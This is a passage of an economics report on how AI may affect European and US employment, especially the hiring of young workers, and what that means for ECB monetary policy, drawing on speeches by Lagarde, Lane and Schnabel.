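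The two declines probably reinforce each other. Employers often have to replace people who leave, so fewer departures mean fewer vacancies, and fewer vacancies make people less likely to leave. Part of the fall in hiring could therefore come from people staying in their jobs, even if AI had taken over none of their tasks. People already in these jobs are safer than newcomers, but some are stuck in jobs they would otherwise have left.

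The finding on total employment is also only partly reassuring, because it compares firms, while the hiring figures compare occupations. A firm that uses AI intensively could hire fewer junior analysts and more experienced engineers and still have as many staff as before.

It is less certain that AI caused the drop in hiring. The ECB was raising interest rates rapidly in late 2022, which tends to slow hiring. Comparing exposed occupations with the least exposed ones is a poor way to isolate AI's effect if the slowdown hit office work harder than other work. Working from home is another possible cause. Moder and Pommer mention research by Lambert and Schindler, who found that the jobs most exposed to generative AI are largely the ones people can do from home. Lambert and Schindler therefore question whether AI is replacing junior workers.

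Studies elsewhere disagree on whether AI has affected young people's employment. Lodefalk and colleagues found little evidence that AI had reduced the total number of jobs, but found that it had slowed hiring of the youngest workers, especially in exposed occupations where many young women work (ProMarket). In Norway, which is outside the euro area, Facius and Iacono used data going back to 2015 and could not attribute changes in young people's employment to AI, though they saw hints that exposed occupations might become harder to enter (AlphaGalileo's *AI Is Not Displacing Young Job Seekers*).

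Still, the French figures are a warning, partly because they look like a reversal. Albanesi and colleagues found that exposed occupations with younger workers grew especially fast between 2011 and 2019. If firms now offer fewer first jobs, Lagarde's plan to invest in skills also becomes harder to carry out, since people learn much of their work by doing it. Lagarde told Parliament that she was watching for redundancies, but in Europe those may come only after several years of firms hiring fewer beginners.

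### What the US figures may mean for Europe

Moder and Pommer looked at the United States because they expected AI's effects to appear there first. Many of the most advanced users of AI are American, and the labour market is relatively flexible. They sorted occupations by the risk that AI would replace the worker, using a version of the Felten score that also accounts for how far AI complements the work. For example, a programmer and a computer science teacher are equally exposed, but the teacher is at less risk because AI complements teaching more than programming.

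Between 2019 and 2025, US employment in high-risk occupations, which include economists and graphic designers, fell by more than 4% on average. In low-risk occupations, such as electricians and high school teachers, it rose by 13%. The high-risk share of all US employment fell from 35% to 33%. Moder and Pommer then adjusted for industry trends to avoid attributing job losses to AI when they had other causes, such as a factory moving abroad. After this adjustment, employment in high-risk occupations still grew by about 15 percentage points less than in low-risk ones. They found no significant difference in wages.

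The researchers conclude that AI has already shifted jobs from some occupations to others, and that the shift sped up after ChatGPT. Their method doesn't establish the first claim, because they measured which jobs AI could replace, but not whether employers were using it. About half of the period they studied came before ChatGPT, and the period includes the pandemic, which changed the demand for many occupations at once. They acknowledge that the effect on total employment is unclear, and cite another study that found no significant rise in unemployment among the US workers most exposed to AI.

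A US Census Bureau working paper, *You're (not) Hired*, has better evidence on timing. In the most AI-exposed fifth of industries and states, employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT appeared, mainly because firms hired fewer of them. American firms cut back this way even though they can dismiss people fairly easily, so Europe's job protection cannot be the whole explanation for what happened in France.

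Firms that find it expensive to dismiss workers tend to wait for people to leave, which could still make the pattern stronger. Total employment would then fall more slowly than in the United States, and more of the harm would fall on newcomers.

Slower adoption may also delay the effects. Ferrando and colleagues cite a survey that found about 70% of firms using AI across the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia, which matches the euro area. But euro area firms spend less on digital technology, which made up about 13% of all investment there in 2025, compared with 27% in the United States. Rebuilding an accounts department around AI takes far more investment than using a chatbot to draft letters, and is more likely to change how many people a firm needs.

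The mix of industries matters because significant use of AI is most common in information technology and research, and rare in construction, hotels and transport. Europe has a smaller tech sector, so fewer of its workers are in the industries where job losses would probably start. Use also varies by country. In the Netherlands and Belgium, nearly one firm in five already makes significant use of AI, compared with 7% across the euro area, so effects like those in the United States could appear in those two countries well before they are visible in the euro area average.

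## What changes in work would mean for monetary policy

Markus Ferber's question to Lagarde in February 2026 was ultimately about interest rates, because in the American argument he described, lower inflation would allow lower rates. He attributed the argument to someone he didn't name who was due to become responsible for stable money. The description fits Kevin Warsh, who by the summer was chair of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank.

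In the European Parliament transcript, Lagarde's answer covers investment, productivity and jobs but not interest rates. A short answer on rates would have been difficult, because AI could push them up or down. Philip Lane, the ECB's chief economist, gave the reasons in two speeches. He delivered the fuller one, *AI and the euro area economy* (Lane, 2026), in Frankfurt on 23 March, and a colleague read out the shorter one, *AI and monetary policy* (Lane, 2026), in Rome on 6 July. Lane noted in July that his views were not necessarily those of the Governing Council, which sets the ECB's rates.

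### Why the ECB cares about jobs

The ECB defines price stability, its main task, as inflation of 2% over the medium term. It has no target for employment. Jobs matter to its rate decisions mainly because they affect prices. People in secure jobs spend more, and employers who cannot find staff raise pay and then often raise prices. Both pressures weaken when the economy has slack, meaning unused capacity, including people who want work and cannot find it.

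The Federal Reserve has a dual mandate, which covers employment as well as prices, and some people want the ECB to have one too. Isabel Schnabel, who sits on the ECB's Executive Board with Lagarde and Lane, argued in *Navigating inflation and employment in an era of supply shocks and AI* (2026) that this would rarely change policy much. When demand weakens, she said, inflation falls and unemployment rises, so a central bank pursuing either goal would cut rates. It would raise them when demand overheats.

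The goals conflict when something makes production more expensive. Costly energy, for example, both raises prices and destroys jobs. Schnabel thinks that central banks with either mandate must then above all keep their commitment to stable prices credible. The ECB soon faced such a case. In June 2026, after war in the Middle East had driven up energy prices, it raised rates by a quarter of a percentage point, even though Lagarde said that demand for labour had "cooled further", according to the broker TMGM's *Lagarde speech*.

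Schnabel hopes AI will instead raise productivity and ease the labour shortages caused by ageing and lower immigration. If AI cuts costs while displacing workers, inflation falls as unemployment rises, and both mandates again point to lower rates. But if AI displaces workers while spending on data centres pushes prices up, the mandates conflict, and a dual mandate would matter more than Schnabel's general argument suggests.

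### Cheaper production

The American argument for lower rates depends on unit labour costs, the cost of the labour in each unit of output. Their growth is roughly wage growth minus labour productivity growth. Lagarde told Parliament that wage growth should slow to around 3%. With productivity growth of an assumed 1% a year, unit labour costs would grow by about 2%. Prices would also rise by about 2% if other costs and profit margins kept pace.

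The table adds the two estimates of AI's yearly effect that Lagarde cited in April 2025, first with wage growth unchanged and then with wages keeping up with productivity.

| | Wage growth | Productivity growth | Growth in unit labour costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 3% | 1% (assumed) | 2% |
| AI adds 0.3 points | 3% | 1.3% | 1.7% |
| AI adds 0.3 points, wages keep up | 3.3% | 1.3% | 2% |
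| AI adds 1.5 points | 3% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| AI adds 1.5 points, wages keep up | 4.5% | 2.5% | 2% |

The 0.3-point estimate is for total factor productivity (TFP) growth, so the table probably understates its effect. Firms tend to invest more per worker when technology improves, which raises output per worker further. In a standard growth model where a third of income goes to capital, 0.3 points of TFP growth eventually add about 0.45 points to labour productivity growth.

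Even so, only the larger estimate would leave room for much lower rates, and the ECB's own figures are close to the smaller one. Lane reported that ECB staff expect AI to add around 0.2 percentage points a year to TFP growth if it spreads as slowly as earlier technologies, and 0.3 to 0.4 points if it spreads faster. Lagarde gave Parliament the 0.3 to 0.4 point range on 28 September (Torbidoni, 2026, *Lagarde mette in guardia dalla 'bolla' dell'IA*).

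The relief may also be temporary. Suppose wages grow by 3% a year for three years while productivity grows by 2.5%. Pay would then be about 4.5% lower than if it had kept up. If workers win that back over the next three years, wages grow by 6% a year and unit labour costs by 3.5%. A central bank that had cut rates because it thought inflation was permanently lower would then have to raise them again.

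### Spending that comes before the extra output

AI could also raise inflation before lowering it. Lane starts from a textbook case in which everyone understands that AI will make them permanently richer. A couple who expect much higher pay in five years might order a new kitchen now, but the builder isn't yet more productive, so the extra demand raises prices.

Lane doubts that people will behave like this. They don't know how large or lasting the gains will be or whether they will share in them, and they are slow to change their spending habits. He finds it more plausible that they will adjust gradually as their incomes change, which would make the early effect on inflation much smaller.

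Investment is less easily delayed. Someone has to build the data centres and buy the chips before AI can produce anything, and the data centres also need electricity. Lane cites ECB research on an extreme case in which gas supplies all the extra power data centres use. In that case, gas prices in Europe would rise by about 9%, though AI would account for only about two percentage points of the increase.

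How much of this pressure reaches Europe depends on where companies invest in AI. If that investment stays mostly in the United States and China, Europe gets little of the extra demand but still pays more for energy and components that are in demand worldwide. But Europe is investing too, with digital investment reaching an estimated 3.3% of euro area GDP in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Lane Says AI Spending Supports Euro-Area Growth as Productivity Effects Remain Uncertain* (2026).

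Fear of losing a job has the opposite effect, because worried people save more. In the ECB's 2025 consumer survey, which Lane cites, 23% of workers expected new technology to harm their job or their prospects over the next five years, while 43% expected it to help. If the worried 23% earned average pay and each saved another 2% of it, workers' total spending would fall by nearly 0.5% of their total pay, even if no one lost a job.

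The effect on inflation also depends on who receives the gains. Lane points out that demand may grow less if most of the income goes to owners of capital, because wealthier people save more of what they earn. A boom that widens inequality could therefore produce less inflation than one that raises everyone's pay.

### Weaker bargaining power

AI can hold down wages even where it does not replace anyone. An accounts clerk who knows that the firm could buy software instead may not ask for a raise. If wages then grow by 2.5% instead of 3%, and productivity still grows by 1%, unit labour costs grow by 1.5% instead of 2%. Inflation would fall, as in the American argument, but because of slower wage growth rather than faster productivity growth.

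Lane expects something like this. In a university lecture on 23 September 2026, he said that the ECB saw no strong pressure on wages despite rising inflation. trend's *EZB-Chefökonom* (2026) describes competition from China and AI as leverage for firms. Three weeks later, WinFuture's *EZB-Chefökonom* (2026) reported that he thought the growing use of AI in European firms would probably weaken workers' position and leave them worse off financially.

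After an energy shock, a central bank worries that workers will demand higher pay to cover their bills and that firms will raise prices again to cover the pay. If workers have too little bargaining power to win higher pay, the ECB can raise interest rates less. But their pay then buys less and they cut their spending, a harm that would not appear in any count of redundancies.

### The natural rate of interest

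Low inflation would not guarantee low interest rates, because AI may also change the natural rate of interest, the inflation-adjusted rate that neither speeds up nor slows down inflation. Lane describes it as the rate at which the amount people want to save equals the amount firms want to invest. If firms borrow heavily to invest in AI and households save less because they expect to be richer, the natural rate rises. A central bank that then leaves its own rate unchanged will unintentionally stimulate the economy.

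Economists can only estimate the natural rate. In March, Lane presented ECB staff estimates of about 1.75% to 2.5%, or about −0.25% to 0.5% after subtracting 2% inflation. The ECB's key rate was 2% at the time, so policy was roughly neutral. If AI raised the natural rate by one percentage point, the ECB would need a key rate of about 3% for the same effect. Lane saw no material change so far. He linked the slight rise in the top of the range to rising long-term market rates, which partly reflected expected government spending and the ECB's smaller role in the bond market.

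He distinguishes two long-run paths. If AI spreads and then matures, as most technologies have, productivity ends up higher but its growth returns to its earlier pace, and the natural rate eventually falls back. If AI speeds up innovation itself, growth stays higher and so does the natural rate. If Lagarde's Bratislava argument about faster research is right, interest rates could stay higher, the reverse of what Ferber asked about.

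Lane also describes how Europe could end up with lower rates. European investors might put their money into American and Chinese AI while European firms pay to use it. Incomes in Europe could still be high, but with little investment at home, the natural rate there would fall. Some of this is already visible, since euro area payments to owners of US intellectual property have grown fivefold in a decade. Lane concludes that the overall effect on the natural rate is uncertain.

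### How Lagarde proposes to decide

Lagarde explained how she handles such uncertainty later in the February hearing, when another member of Parliament asked how she made policy in an unstable world. She said the ECB decides meeting by meeting and supplements its forecasts with scenario analysis, which examines what would happen if a particular event occurred. It also uses sensitivity analysis, which changes one assumption at a time to see how much the result depends on it. Sensitivity analysis is useful here because, in the staff estimates for TFP, changing only the speed at which AI spreads can roughly double the gain.

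A week later in Bologna, Lagarde explained in *Technology, fragmentation and the new uncertainty* (2026) why ordinary forecasts are not enough. She drew on the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, where past experience gives usable probabilities, and uncertainty, where the system that produced the past data is changing. She said the usual models reflect a world with stable trade and no technology as pervasive as AI. She compared the higher estimate of AI's benefit, up to 1.5 points a year, with an estimate that a severe breakdown in trade could cost up to 7% of world output over a decade.

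Her own example shows the value and limits of scenarios. In March 2022, just after Russia invaded Ukraine, the ECB's main forecast put that year's inflation at around 5%, while its adverse scenario went above 7%. Inflation turned out to be over 8%, so the scenario was closer than the forecast but still too mild. The scenarios she listed in Bologna covered gas, war, trade and defence, but not AI. By the end of October the ECB had an AI scenario, which Lane presented, with higher output but fewer jobs in IT.

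Lagarde also recommended looking back to the 1920s, a period the models don't cover. Output per worker in American manufacturing nearly doubled between 1919 and 1929, and share prices rose almost sixfold from 1921, before the crash and the Depression. She blamed much of the damage on the collapse of international cooperation, and warned that AI depends even more on trade because no country makes all the parts it needs.

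In her speech of 29 June at the ECB's annual conference in Sintra, Portugal, *Back to basics in an uncertain environment* (ECB, 2026), Lagarde refused to say where interest rates were going. She instead offered "framework guidance", which explains how the bank will decide rather than what it will do. According to Euronews (2026), the bank will consider the inflation outlook, underlying inflation and how strongly its policy affects the economy, but not employment, though employment influences all three.

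She then joined Warsh and the heads of the British and Canadian central banks on a panel about what AI means for growth, prices and financial stability. The Next Web (2026) reports that nobody there could say with confidence whether AI would make their work easier or harder. According to Reuters' *Analysis-AI hopes and fears dominate global central bank meet* (2026), the general view at the conference was that AI could cause problems in labour and financial markets that central bankers cannot yet imagine.

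### Lasting displacement or a passing downturn

One such problem would be a rise in unemployment that the ECB could not explain. Suppose two firms each dismiss ten accounts clerks, the first because it has lost orders and the second because software now handles its invoices. The unemployment figures include all twenty clerks but do not record why they lost their jobs. If the ECB cuts rates, the first firm's customers start buying again and it needs its clerks back. The second firm also gets more orders, but the software handles the extra invoices, so it does not need its clerks. Much of the extra spending goes to businesses that are already short of electricians or nurses, and wages and prices there rise.

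Lower rates would still help the second group somewhat. Displaced clerks spend less, which lowers inflation as any loss of income does and gives the ECB a reason to ease. Employers are also more willing to train beginners when they cannot find experienced staff. But cheaper borrowing cannot restore the old jobs, and a central bank that kept cutting rates to bring them back would cause inflation.

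The ECB could also make the opposite mistake and treat an ordinary downturn as displacement by AI. It would then keep rates too high and leave people out of work for longer than necessary. Some would lose skills and contacts, so part of the rise in unemployment would outlast the downturn.

Output can help distinguish displacement by AI from a downturn, because it falls along with employment in a downturn but can keep growing when workers are displaced. Lane reported in March that the very large companies the ECB regularly interviews had a weak outlook for jobs even though business was improving, and that they named AI as one of the main reasons. That looks more like displacement than a downturn. However, the ECB's broader survey of firms found no overall effect on employment, and managers may prefer to cite AI as the reason for cuts they would have made anyway.

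The two can also happen together. Lane warns that firms could shed more workers in a recession because AI gives them a substitute. While business is good, a firm might keep clerks it could do without, then dismiss them when sales fall and buy software instead of rehiring when sales recover. At first this would look like a normal recession to the ECB, which would probably be right to cut rates. It would learn only in the recovery, perhaps a year or two later, that many of the jobs were not coming back.

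### The Venice speech: crises and jobs

On 17 June 2026, Lagarde spoke in Venice at a symposium on work and AI. According to Stan, she said that in recent history financial crises had destroyed more jobs and savings than technology ever had. She added that Europe could not stop AI but could prepare for it, and that preventing AI from causing a financial crisis was "how we at the ECB can best serve the people of Europe", in the translation in Il Sole 24 Ore's *ECB*.

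Whether Lagarde's historical claim holds depends on which job losses one counts. Tractors and other machines eliminated most farm jobs in western Europe during the twentieth century, more jobs than any financial crisis destroyed. But that took decades, and factories and offices hired millions of people in the meantime. Crises destroy jobs within months and create few new ones, so Lagarde is probably right about sudden losses that leave people without other work to move into. It is disputed whether AI will eliminate jobs as gradually as tractors did, with new jobs appearing elsewhere in the meantime.

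Lagarde's evidence that a crisis was near was modest. She said that when share prices and private debt both rise strongly, a financial crisis follows within two years in one case out of seven. She also said that growth in private debt was contained at the time, so the condition was not fully met, according to Il Sole 24 Ore. By the hearing on 28 September, however, she was warning of an AI bubble and of the danger that companies' debts posed to markets. The head of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, listed an abrupt end to the AI investment boom among the world economy's main vulnerabilities in *Strengthening foundations for the future* (Hernández de Cos, 2026).

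A crisis could also start with an attack on banks. The ECB had tested 109 banks against a severe AI-powered cyberattack, and Lagarde said in Venice that she would write to the banks' chief executives about their defences. In November she called such threats her biggest immediate concern for global finance (EconoTimes, *Lagarde Says AI-Amplified Cyber Threat Is Her Biggest Concern for Finance*, 2026).

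Lagarde's conclusion about the ECB's role is stronger than her historical argument. The ECB supervises large banks and can lend to them in a panic, but it cannot retrain anyone or pay unemployment benefit. It should therefore concentrate on crises even if technology turns out to threaten more jobs. Lane's warning about recessions also supports her conclusion. If firms replace workers with AI mainly when sales collapse, preventing a collapse would slow job losses from AI and give people more time to find other work.

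But a financial crisis is most likely if AI disappoints investors or if criminals use it to attack banks. Workers could also lose out if AI succeeds as investors hope, because AI companies are valued partly on the money their customers expect to save on staff. Firms could then dismiss workers such as accounts clerks while share prices stayed high and banks remained sound.
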